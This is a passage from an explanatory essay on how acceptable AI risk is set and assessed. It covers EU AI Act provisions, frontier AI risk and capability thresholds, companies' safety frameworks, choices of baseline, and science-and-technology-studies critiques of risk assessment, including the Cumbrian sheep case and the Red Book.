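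Fraser and Bello y Villarino would replace "as far as possible" with a test of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. In common law countries, judges consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless.

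Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge several objections. People disagree about how to weigh these factors, and even judges find it hard. Engineers would have to do it before anyone had used the system, while working for a company that saves money if it resolves doubts in its own favour. The phrase "as far as possible" at least signals that regulators won't tolerate recklessness. They reply that the test can give more weight to safety than to cost, as ALARP does, and that regulators and affected people should help to apply it.

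Their main point seems right, because a claimant who knows that the supplier used $2,000 and a factor of five can argue that losing a month's rent is worse than the supplier assumed, but she can't dispute a figure that nobody wrote down. Under a reasonableness test, however, a supplier could still call its decision reasonable and keep the calculation to itself, so claimants would also need a right to see it.

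The final Act is a compromise. The European Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final version of that provision contains neither that phrase nor the reference to experts and stakeholders. The Act did take "technically feasible" from the Parliament's draft, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred it to "as far as possible". But they thought it would be practicable only if other parts of the article limited it, because something can be feasible and still not worth doing. The final article does set some limits by requiring measures to be "appropriate and targeted". Lawyers still disagree about whether providers may weigh costs or benefits, and *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis.

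### The people who write the standards

Providers will look for the answer in technical standards. Under the Act, a provider can show compliance by following standards from European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, and in most cases it certifies itself. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a new standard, EN 18228, that turns the Act's risk management requirements into a structured process. The Act depends heavily on such standards. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, legislators postponed the deadlines partly so that the standards would be ready first.

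Engineers are well placed to specify how to test software, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. Most members of these bodies come from the technology industry and have little experience of human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money to take part, and some are not eligible. The Commission did ask the standards bodies to involve these groups and to find experts in fundamental rights.

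The 2021 draft also required providers to take account of the "state of the art", which in medical devices has come to mean something like current good practice in industry. This gives the largest companies a lot of influence. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in AI, a change it made to keep up with OpenAI. Competition with OpenAI is a poor reason for changing how much risk the public bears, although Google's earlier caution may have been excessive.

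A standards body could avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable by describing a process and letting each provider set the level. That returns the decision to the provider, which can now say that it followed the standard.

### Is an acceptable risk a reason for trust?

The Commission presented the Act as a way to make AI trustworthy, so that more people would use it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the 2021 draft confused trustworthiness with acceptability of risk. An expert group advising the Commission had defined trustworthy AI more broadly, to include being lawful and ethical. Under the draft, a system counted as trustworthy once its risks were judged acceptable, and developers would make most of those judgements.

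Suppose two agencies use the same software, which wrongly refuses 1 claimant in 1,000. One publishes its errors, answers appeals within a week and repays what it owes. The other denies that errors happen and loses track of appeals. The risk of a wrongful refusal is identical, but only the first agency deserves much trust. Laux and colleagues think trustworthiness depends on institutions as well as the software and has to be built and maintained over time, so nobody can certify it before launch.

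Claimants also usually have to accept whatever system the agency uses, whereas a shopper who distrusts a company's software can use another shop. Laux and colleagues add that groups who have suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust an official seal that others accept. The draft defined roles for providers, users, distributors and several authorities, but none for the people a system makes decisions about.

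The Act is less static than this criticism might suggest. Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life, including a review of data collected after launch. Certificates also have some value, because few claimants could inspect the software themselves. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE mark as a shortcut that replaces such an inspection, with regulators overseeing certification. But a claimant who relies on the mark also relies on the provider's view of how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, which she may never have seen.

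### A limit for frontier AI

The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, raise the same problem on a larger scale. A company that releases one accepts some chance that criminals will use it to attack a hospital or terrorists will use it to build a weapon, and most of the possible victims are not its customers.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that companies and regulators state how much of this risk is too much. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was fine. (It also gives the company a reason to produce a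 low estimate, so they suggest that regulators check the figures.)

Someone has to make three trade-offs to set the limit systematically, including one between harms and benefits. Shipping regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, and measured the benefit by the industry's revenue. This method would work badly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in a company's revenue. It could also let a company impose more risk on the public simply because its product was more profitable.

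Another trade-off is between safety and cost. A regulator can set a looser limit if reducing the risk is expensive. Alternatively, it can set an upper limit that applies whatever the cost, and a lower limit above which the company must keep reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The remaining trade-off, about uncertainty, is the one Rudner described between false alarms and misses. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that is larger for more serious and irreversible harms, but people who agree on every estimate can still want different margins.

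Many regulators avoid these trade-offs by copying a limit from another industry, but they also copy the judgement behind it, and the limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly chance of one in a million. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels allows one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

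The scope of a risk limit matters as much as the number. A company that allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster for each of ten separate dangers has accepted a total chance of about 1 in 1,000. If it counts only harm within twelve months of release, it leaves out harm from a weapon that takes three years to build.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits on acceptable risk, because the public bears the harm. But they don't think anyone should rely on these risk thresholds alone yet, because risk estimates are too unreliable. For now, they want companies to use risk thresholds to choose *capability thresholds*, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards.

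### What companies have committed to

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that companies usually use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable, without stating the likelihood and severity of harm they would tolerate. They have a good practical reason for this, because a company can test whether its model can break into a computer network, but not how many criminals will try to use it.

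Those criminals are still part of the risk. Suppose a model can carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish. If 50 groups use it, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of shutting down a hospital, we should expect one shutdown a year. With 500 groups, we should expect ten. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold can't distinguish them. An outsider also can't tell from the threshold whether the company would accept one shutdown a year, ten, or none. Capability thresholds are even less suited to risks such as discrimination, which may depend more on how people use a model than on how powerful it is.

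After a model crosses the threshold, the company has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. If the company writes only that they must be "adequate", it hasn't stated how much risk it accepts.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework, apply criteria for accepting risk, and include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, for improvements after testing, and for safeguards that people get around. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that companies' frameworks often lack such margins. The code lets companies express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which different companies could easily use for different levels of risk.

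*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none described a process for choosing a tolerance. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on their risk tolerance.

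Some companies gave part of an answer by specifying an amount of harm. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from attacks with weapons of mass destruction or on critical infrastructure. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it did hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept, which could be anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million.

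These scores measure what companies wrote down, not how carefully they behave. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write the third-placed framework, G42's. Low scores may also be natural in such a young field. But written commitments now have legal weight, because a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A violation will be difficult to prove if the company has promised only to keep risk "acceptable".

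### Compared with what?

A limit also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a system passes. People can count all of the system's harm or only the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway, which is called *marginal risk*.

Suppose the agency will accept System A only if it causes no more wrongful refusals than the baseline. The system wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 claimants, or 200 a year. Caseworkers currently make 300 wrongful refusals a year, and the best software on the market would make 120.

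| Baseline | Wrongful refusals under the baseline | Difference made by System A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 200 more | fails |
| Human staff | 300 | 100 fewer | passes |
| Best available system | 120 | 80 more | fails |

Each comparison is useful for a different purpose. A claimant who wrongly loses her payment has reason to compare the software's error rate with zero, since she was entitled to the money. The comparison with caseworkers is useful to an official deciding whether to automate, and the comparison with the best software is useful to an official deciding what to buy. A supplier can truthfully advertise "a third fewer errors than human staff" even though its customer could prevent 80 more wrongful refusals by buying from a competitor.

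*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that frontier developers use several baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Comparing each model with the previous one can let risk grow unnoticed. If the agency accepted 10 per cent more errors with each new version, ten updates would raise wrongful refusals from 200 to about 519 a year, even though every update had passed.

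Percentages can also mislead by leaving out how common a harm already is. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks, so they recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms.

A company can reasonably argue for using competitors as the baseline, because withholding its model may prevent little harm if criminals can already use a rival's equally dangerous one. Anthropic's framework, in the version scored in 2025, said that in such a case the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", and OpenAI's had a similar clause. But the rival can reason the same way. Suppose a model would raise the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 to 2 per cent if no rival had released one like it, but from 2 to only 2.1 per cent if a rival had. A company that limits added risk to half a percentage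 point would withhold the model in the first case and release it in the second. If two such companies each expect the other to release, both may do so, although neither would have released alone.

### The case for local decisions

NIST does not set one level of acceptable risk for everyone, though these problems might suggest that a regulator should. Its reason is that risk tolerance is "highly contextual". An error rate that is tolerable in software that recommends films would be unacceptable in software that reads cancer scans.

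Even within public benefits, a single limit on errors can do harm. Suppose a flood damages 10,000 homes and the government offers emergency grants. Software could pay people within a day but would wrongly refuse 1 in 100 households. Those households could appeal and get their money a week later. Caseworkers would wrongly refuse only 1 in 2,000 but would take two months. A national limit of 1 in 1,000 would rule out the software, which would prevent 95 wrongful refusals but make households wait two months for their money. Whoever set that limit would have decided that accuracy mattered more than speed, and many of the flooded households would probably disagree.

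Regulators also know less than companies about what a new model can do, although they may know more about who wants to misuse it. A limit they set too early could be far too strict or far too lax.

This is a good argument for leaving the decision to people who know the circumstances. It is a weaker argument for leaving it to the supplier, which knows the software but may know little about living without a payment for two months. In the flood, the households know most about what a delay would cost them. (A later section covers ways of involving people like them.)

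A regulator can also set outer limits and let others decide within them. Britain regulates its nuclear industry this way, using the same figures as HSE for risks to the public. Between the unacceptable level of 1 in 10,000 a year and the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which can differ from plant to plant. A legislature could forbid any benefits system that exposes a claimant to more than a 1 in 100 chance of wrongful refusal, and let agencies choose between speed and accuracy below that limit. The limit would still be a value judgement, but voters could see who had made it and vote them out.

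## How does the assessment process itself shape what counts as a risk?

If a legislature forbids more than a 1 in 100 chance of wrongful refusal, someone has to count the wrongful refusals. Suppose the benefits agency counts a refusal as wrongful only if the claimant appeals and wins. System A wrongly refuses 200 people a year, but only 40 of them appeal. All 40 win, so the agency records 40 wrongful refusals. If the agency then replaces its telephone line for appeals with a 12-page form, and half of those 40 people give up, it will record only 20, and the system will look twice as safe even though it still wrongly refuses the same people.

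Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) examine how scientists, engineers and officials produce knowledge and how societies use it. Many of them think that in every risk assessment, institutions help to make the risks they report by deciding what to look for, whom to ask and what to accept as evidence. The modest reading of this claim, which has good evidence behind it, is that the official list of risks depends on who drew it up. A stronger reading is that there is no fact about how dangerous something is apart from what institutions say about it.

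### Which dangers people notice

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made an early version of the argument in *Risk and Culture* (1982). (Mary Douglas is not the Heather Douglas who wrote about the dioxin slides.) Nobody can worry about every danger, and Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people select the dangers that support their idea of how to live together. In their account, members of a hierarchy, such as an army, fear threats to order, while people who live by trade fear threats to the market. Small voluntary groups, which they call sects, fear pollution and other disasters that they can blame on big business and government. Sects can't force anyone to stay, and warnings about a wicked outside world help hold them together.

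This idea became known as the cultural theory of risk, and it offers a reason why people's opinions on unrelated dangers tend to go together. But Douglas and Wildavsky applied it mainly to American environmentalists. A group's motive for warning of pollution doesn't show that the warning is false, and the group may also be warning of pollution because there is pollution.

Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested the theory in experiments. For *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2010), they recruited 1,500 American adults and measured how hierarchical or egalitarian, and how individualist or communitarian, each person was. Participants then read about an invented scientist with elite qualifications and saw an extract from his book on climate change. The extract, assigned at random, described either the danger as established or the evidence as unsettled. The researchers then asked whether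 he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

Kahan and his colleagues found that when a scientist warned about climate change, individualists who favoured hierarchy were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to call him an expert. When he had the same qualifications but expressed doubt, the egalitarians were over 50 percentage points less likely than the individualists to call him one. The pattern was similar for nuclear waste and for laws on carrying concealed handguns.

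Two people can therefore both sincerely follow the rule "trust the experts" and still end up with different experts. The participants in this experiment were members of the public judging a stranger from a short text, so it doesn't show that experts' own estimates follow their values. A later experiment by Kahan and others, *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, tested professionals. Its 253 judges were as culturally divided on climate change as the 800 members of the public who took part. But when both groups interpreted statutes, the judges' answers didn't vary with their values, while the public's did. Lawyers also resisted the effect, but law students showed it almost as strongly as the public.

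Training may therefore protect experts from this bias, but only in the work they trained for. An engineer measuring an error rate is probably like a judge deciding a case. But if she also has to decide whether treating claimants with contempt belongs on the list of harms, she may be more like a judge who is asked about climate change.

Psychologists dispute how much the theory explains. It predicted that telling people about a scientific consensus would push opposing groups further apart. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden (2017) defends his own research against Kahan's criticism and argues that this prediction has mostly failed. If he is right, values influence whom people believe, but evidence can still change their minds.

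### Clay, peat and sheep

Experts can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with their politics. The best-known example in science and technology studies began in May 1986, when thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the restrictions affected more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last of them on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after the ban began.

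The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers, traces the failed forecast to the soil in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). The scientists expected each sheep to be contaminated only once, because clay binds caesium chemically and stops plants from absorbing it. But the hills are covered in acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so it passed from the soil to the grass to the sheep and back again. *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* confirms that the Ministry of Agriculture based its advice on studies of lowland farm soils. Scientists had studied peat before, but they had looked at how deep caesium sank and how the soil eroded, not at whether plants could absorb the caesium.

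The farmers didn't know about soil chemistry either, but they did know about sheep. Scientists tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading different amounts on fenced plots and comparing the sheep that grazed there. The farmers warned that these sheep were used to open hillsides and would lose condition behind a fence. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but there was very little of it, and one farmer said the fields would become "a desert in days".

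Some farmers lost faith in the radiation measurements after watching officials take them. One farmer saw 13 or 14 sheep fail the test, but only three failed when the official tested them again. The official had to hold the counter against each sheep's backside while the animal jumped about.

Many farmers suspected that the caesium had come from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated much the same hills. The scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which rises with age because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio is about 10 to 1 in a typical Sellafield sample and about 2 to 1 for Chernobyl. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. When farmers asked for hilltop measurements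 from before 1986, the ministry first sent them figures from after the accident and then figures from the coast.

The farmers weren't right about everything. Some thought that none of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. Some accused the scientists of having known the truth all along, others of arrogant ignorance. Wynne chose a case in which the experts failed badly, so it can't show how often such failures happen. But it does show how competent assessors can miss a danger they had no reason to look for, and overlook knowledge because they don't usually ask for it.

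The benefits agency could easily repeat the mistake about the soil. If the minority that System C refuses lives mainly on seasonal work, and the engineers test the software only on people with monthly wages, they would find no wrongful refusals. In Stirling's terms, they would be in a state of ignorance while believing that they faced a measurable risk. A caseworker in a fishing town could have told them that her clients earn most of their money in four months of the year.

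### Numbers for people who don't trust you

The STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff uses the word *co-production* for the way knowledge and social order shape each other. In Cumbria, for example, officials needed zones on a map to run the ban, so they wanted contamination figures for whole areas. These figures hid large differences between farms in the same valley. The rules then treated the farms as if they were alike: "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe", as one farmer complained. The area figures became important because they suited this system of control.

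In "Technologies of Humility" (2003), Jasanoff argues that governments rely too much on predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. These methods work well on what analysts already know, but they tend to miss questions that were left out at the start. She wants officials to also ask how they have framed the problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how they will learn from what happens. Asking who is vulnerable might have led someone at the benefits agency to consider the seasonal workers. Jasanoff means these questions to supplement forecasts, and an agency that asked them without testing its software would be no better off.

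*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, argues that institutions adopt strict numerical rules when they are weak and outsiders distrust them. Porter describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, the Corps responded by developing cost-benefit analysis into detailed, uniform rules. French state engineers also made calculations, but they had a more secure position and could rely more openly on their own judgement.

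Distrust of officials is often justified, and a fixed rule can protect a claimant from a caseworker who dislikes her. But an agency under attack will want to report whatever it can most easily defend. A hostile budget committee can check the number of wrongful refusals but not a caseworker's impression that the software humiliates people, so the agency has a reason to leave the impression out.

In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Michael Power, who studies accounting and auditing, argues that organisations increasingly manage a secondary risk to their own reputation if something goes wrong. Suppose an analyst at the agency thinks a system is safe. If she writes "low risk" and it fails, people will blame her. If she writes "medium risk" and adds two pages of disclaimers, she is protected from blame whether or not it fails, but her manager learns less. When everyone does this, the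 agency accumulates warnings and finds it harder to tell which ones matter.

*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* predicts similar pressures on companies that have to assess their own software. Fear of liability and the desire for profit will make it hard to get them to consider social effects early, when a design is still easy to change. But the article argues that record-keeping is more promising, because even incomplete records can help policymakers write better rules later.

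### From harm to "impact"

An algorithmic impact assessment describes what a decision system may do to people, usually before anyone uses it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared proposals for these assessments with older kinds, such as environmental and human rights assessments. They distinguish a *harm*, what happens to people, from an *impact*, a measurable substitute that an institution has agreed to act on.

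If someone wants to build a factory beside a river, assessors estimate how polluted the water would be with the factory and without it, and call the difference the impact. That figure doesn't show whether a child would fall ill from drinking the water. To work that out, the assessors need a chemist who knows how the pollutants move through the ground and a doctor who knows what they do to the body.

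The impacts an assessment lists can be far removed from the harm people suffered. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, where it had been accused of helping to spread hatred before some 650,000 Rohingya refugees fled to Bangladesh. The assessors listed impacts on rights such as security. One was that accounts used to incite violence "may not be identified and removed". According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report did not mention the refugee crisis and used the word "genocide" only twice. The assessors had followed the accepted guidelines, which direct assessors to examine the state of rights in a country, not what happened to particular people.

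In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software helps officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The software has no direct measure of abuse, so its developers had it predict whether someone would report the child again and whether the authorities would place the child in foster care. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that these outcomes reflect what neighbours and officials do. If they report poor families more readily than rich ones for the same behaviour, the software will rate poor children as in more danger. The benefits agency makes a similar substitution when it counts successful appeals instead of wrongful refusals.

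A substitute measure can be good, and some harms can't be measured any other way, but it is hard to know how good a substitute is. Metcalf and colleagues describe an "assessor's regress". The agency assesses a system to find out what harms it causes. To judge whether that assessment was good enough, the agency needs to know whether it caught all the harms, which takes another assessment. Auditors don't end the regress, because someone then has to check the auditors.

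Metcalf and colleagues think people can stop the regress only by agreeing on what is enough. Regulators, developers, independent researchers and the people affected should reach that agreement together, because none of them knows enough alone. They also want a body outside the company with the power to demand changes. Facebook decided for itself how to respond to its report, although it removed the commander of Myanmar's armed forces from its platform under public pressure.

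Agreement is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since people can agree on something false. When four of seven pathologists voted that a rat had a tumour, the vote added no evidence beyond their individual opinions. The case for an outside check is stronger. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis software by skin colour and gender together, and found that it did worst on darker-skinned women. A follow-up study found that the products they had tested were by then significantly less biased than products they hadn't tested. The harm already existed, but it became a problem for the companies after outsiders chose a different way to count errors.

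### Rights as yardstick and as thing at risk

The sociologist Isabel Kusche (2024) compared drafts of the EU's AI Act with the final text. She argues that lawmakers have created a paradox by treating fundamental rights both as the fixed standard for judging AI systems and as the thing that AI puts at risk.

Using rights as both the standard and the thing at risk doesn't sound very paradoxical. Food safety inspectors use people's health as their standard, and health is also what bad food endangers. Kusche says the paradox weakens because rights are general principles, while the Act contains more specific rules. But a doctor can usually tell whether someone has food poisoning without deciding how much health matters. To decide whether an AI system violates a right, a court has to weigh that right against other rights and aims, so measuring the risk already involves the value judgement that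 was supposed to come afterwards.

Kusche finds the same problem in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, education and access to public services. Each item is plausible, but legislators negotiated the list, and no rule explains why it includes these uses and not others. The European Commission may add a use if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed, yet the Act gives no method for comparing, for example, a biased exam marker with a biased border check. Kusche argues that the list is a political ranking of values, though it looks like the result of a technical assessment.

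That description is fair, but not necessarily a criticism. Elected politicians are arguably the right people to rank values, and they debated this list in public. It becomes a problem if officials later present the ranking as a measurement, because people who disagree with it will then mistakenly think they need better data rather than a better argument.

Kusche also borrows a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who called a possible harm a *risk* for the people whose decision might cause it and a *danger* for everyone else it might affect. When the agency buys System B, it takes a risk and exposes the claimants to a danger. Winner had a similar complaint about the word "risk", but Luhmann's distinction explains why more testing may not end the conflict, because even if both sides accept the figure of 1 in 1,000, only the agency chose to take that chance.

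### Three stories about AI

Assessors' expectations about what AI will become also affect what they look for. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential views, using one text for each: a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"; and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI harms marginalised people. For each text, Oldenburg and Papyshev examined its vision of the future, its social values, the role it gives to science, and how much control it attributes to people.

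| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | fear and regulation hold back progress | AI entrenches existing injustice |
| Remedy | a global "off switch" | free markets and faster building | community control and the right to refuse |

People with these views would fill in the benefits agency's form very differently. Someone who agreed with Andreessen might list the harm of making claimants wait while the agency runs more tests. Someone from DAIR would ask whether claimants wanted the software at all, and would pay them to help answer. MIRI's staff might see little to worry about in a program that screens claims.

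Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. This seems too harsh, because a doctor who says that an infection will spread unless the patient takes antibiotics isn't a fatalist. Their comparison of the texts is more useful for showing how much each group's list of risks depends on its hopes. Three texts can't represent everyone in these camps, though, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they haven't shown how such ideas reach policymakers.

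### Is danger a matter of opinion?

Critics often accuse this kind of research of relativism. If institutions construct risks, they ask, is a nuclear accident dangerous only because people say so?

Few of these writers believe that risks are unreal, though some of their writing invites the accusation. Mary Douglas later insisted that the dangers were real and that her subject was how people turn them into politics. Metcalf and colleagues say that "constructed" is not the opposite of "real". People invented the temperature scale and decided where to put the thermometer, but a child with a fever is still ill. Wynne, however, calls the scientists' view in Cumbria "just as socially grounded, conditional and value-laden" as the farmers'. That may be true of how each side came to its beliefs. But if it meant that both sides were equally right, Wynne would lose his best evidence, because his account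 depends on the caesium staying in the grass whatever the ministry believed.

Another objection is that the critique offers no way to choose between competing assessments. If every assessment has social origins, pointing them out can't show which one to use. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans took this problem seriously, and argue in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that how far participation in technical decisions extends should depend on what people know. This sometimes calls for more public involvement and sometimes for less. By this test, the scientists should have listened to the farmers about fences because the farmers were experts on hill sheep, even without a certificate, but living near Sellafield didn't make anyone an expert on isotopes.

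Wynne describes how the farmers sensibly judged the scientists by whether their earlier predictions had come true, whether they took account of what other people knew, whether they admitted mistakes, and whom they worked for. An official with no training in statistics could judge a software supplier the same way. Failing these tests doesn't prove a supplier wrong, but a supplier whose last three forecasts failed deserves less trust.

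If social position shapes what ministry scientists see, it presumably also shapes what the sociologists who criticise them see. Wynne (1993), in *Public uptake of science*, asks institutions to examine the commitments that frame their knowledge, and to be consistent, STS scholars must do the same. This scrutiny also applies to Oldenburg and Papyshev, who recommend a "pragmatic" approach in which governments learn from the observed effects of AI and adjust their rules. This approach suits people who worry about harms that have already appeared, although it sounds neutral among the three stories. MIRI's main argument is that by the time anyone observes the harm it fears, it will be too late to adjust. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that pragmatists can prepare for such scenarios and that most AI failures so far have been gradual, but they leave the question open.

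The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette takes a middle position in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). She agrees with the critics that all risk judgements contain values, but thinks cultural theory is wrong to conclude that all such judgements are equally good. Some values are biases that an honest analyst can avoid, as when an analyst leaves out results that would upset a client. The method makes others unavoidable. Even an honest analyst who uses rats to estimate the danger to people has to choose how to extrapolate from rats to people. But the analyst can state that choice, let critics challenge it, and check whether their predictions come true.

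This fits the Cumbrian case better than either extreme. A scientist who had checked the peat first would also have made assumptions, but would have made a better forecast than the scientists who predicted three weeks. Similarly, engineers who test System C on a random sample of all 200,000 claimants still choose what counts as an error, but they are far more likely to find the seasonal workers than engineers who test it only on people with monthly wages.

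Predictions help less when people agree about what will happen but disagree about how to judge it. No future event will show whether the agency wrongs claimants by reading their messages, or how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one leaked psychiatric record. Shrader-Frechette thinks people can still reason about such questions by giving arguments and answering objections. An agency that wants to hear those objections has to find the people who would raise them, and they may be the people who gave up on the 12-page form.

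## Can a risk process be made fair to people with different values?

Suppose the benefits agency finds the people who gave up on the 12-page form, and they disagree with the budget officer and with one another. The agency still has to choose a system. Reformers have proposed several ways to make such a choice fairly: separating the science from the decision, correcting assessors' biases, reporting what follows from several sets of values, and involving the public. All of these help, but each still requires someone to make a value judgement.

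### Facts first, decisions later

In the 1970s, American regulators fought bitter public disputes over asbestos, saccharin and other substances. Congress asked for a study of whether agencies should separate the science from their policy decisions, perhaps by having a single organisation do the science. The National Research Council responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. It defined *risk assessment* as using the facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects people's health, and *risk management* as choosing what to do after weighing that assessment alongside economic, social and political concerns.

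The Red Book committee knew that some policy would remain inside risk assessment, although people often cite the book for dividing facts from values. It found that assessors repeatedly have to make inferences that the evidence doesn't settle, as when they estimate the danger to people from tests on rats. The committee thought such choices could involve policy as well as science, and called them "risk assessment policy".

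The committee also advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, because the move would add no knowledge and would disrupt useful communication between assessors and managers. It wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and documents, and to adopt *inference guidelines*, which specify in advance which method to use when the data are inadequate.

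The agency could use such a guideline for the 20 disputed refusals that determined whether a system passed its test. If it decides before the test that disputed refusals count as errors, no engineer can classify them to suit her manager. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) supports a set policy for much the same reason, to avoid leaving critical choices to individual assessors or to managers who already want a particular result.

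Whoever writes the guideline still makes a value judgement, but she makes it openly, and for every system at once. (Betz would have the engineers report the error rate with and without the disputed cases, but the agency would still have to compare one of those rates with its limit.)

A stricter separation between scientific assessment and value judgements can exclude people's concerns. *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) describes a 1990s trade dispute in which the United States challenged the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the ban. It treated risk assessment as a scientific examination with no place for social value judgements, and held that policymakers must base their later decisions on it. This interpretation was overturned on appeal. Under it, someone who objected to hormones for reasons other than a measurable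 danger to health would have had little to contribute, because experts would have defined the problem before anyone asked about values.

### The right science

In 1996, thirteen years after the Red Book, another committee of the same council concluded that careful science often addressed the wrong question. Its report, the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, recommends that officials, experts and the people affected discuss the problem from the start and throughout the analysis, instead of experts finishing their analysis and then summarising it for everyone else.

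One of its examples is dioxin. In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency completed a $6 million reassessment of the chemical's health risks. The 96-page account of the risk drew on a 2,000-page document and an estimated $1 billion of research, but didn't settle how dangerous dioxin was. A settled answer would have been of limited use anyway, because many of the decisions it might inform were about waste incinerators and contaminated land, where dioxin is one chemical among many. A town deciding whether to accept an incinerator might care more about why it already had so many toxic sites than about the exact risk from dioxin.

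The book describes a similar failure at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the government spent billions of dollars studying whether buried nuclear waste would leak. Many opponents had other objections, which a better estimate of the leakage couldn't have answered. Some thought it unfair to bury the waste in a region that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nation's nuclear test site.

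In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials delayed the definitive risk analysis of a hazardous waste incinerator until after test burns. Some neighbours feared that by then so much money would have gone into the project that the government couldn't refuse it, whatever the tests found, so they distrusted the whole assessment. Claimants could reasonably suspect the same if the benefits agency asked for their views on a software pilot only after signing a five-year contract.

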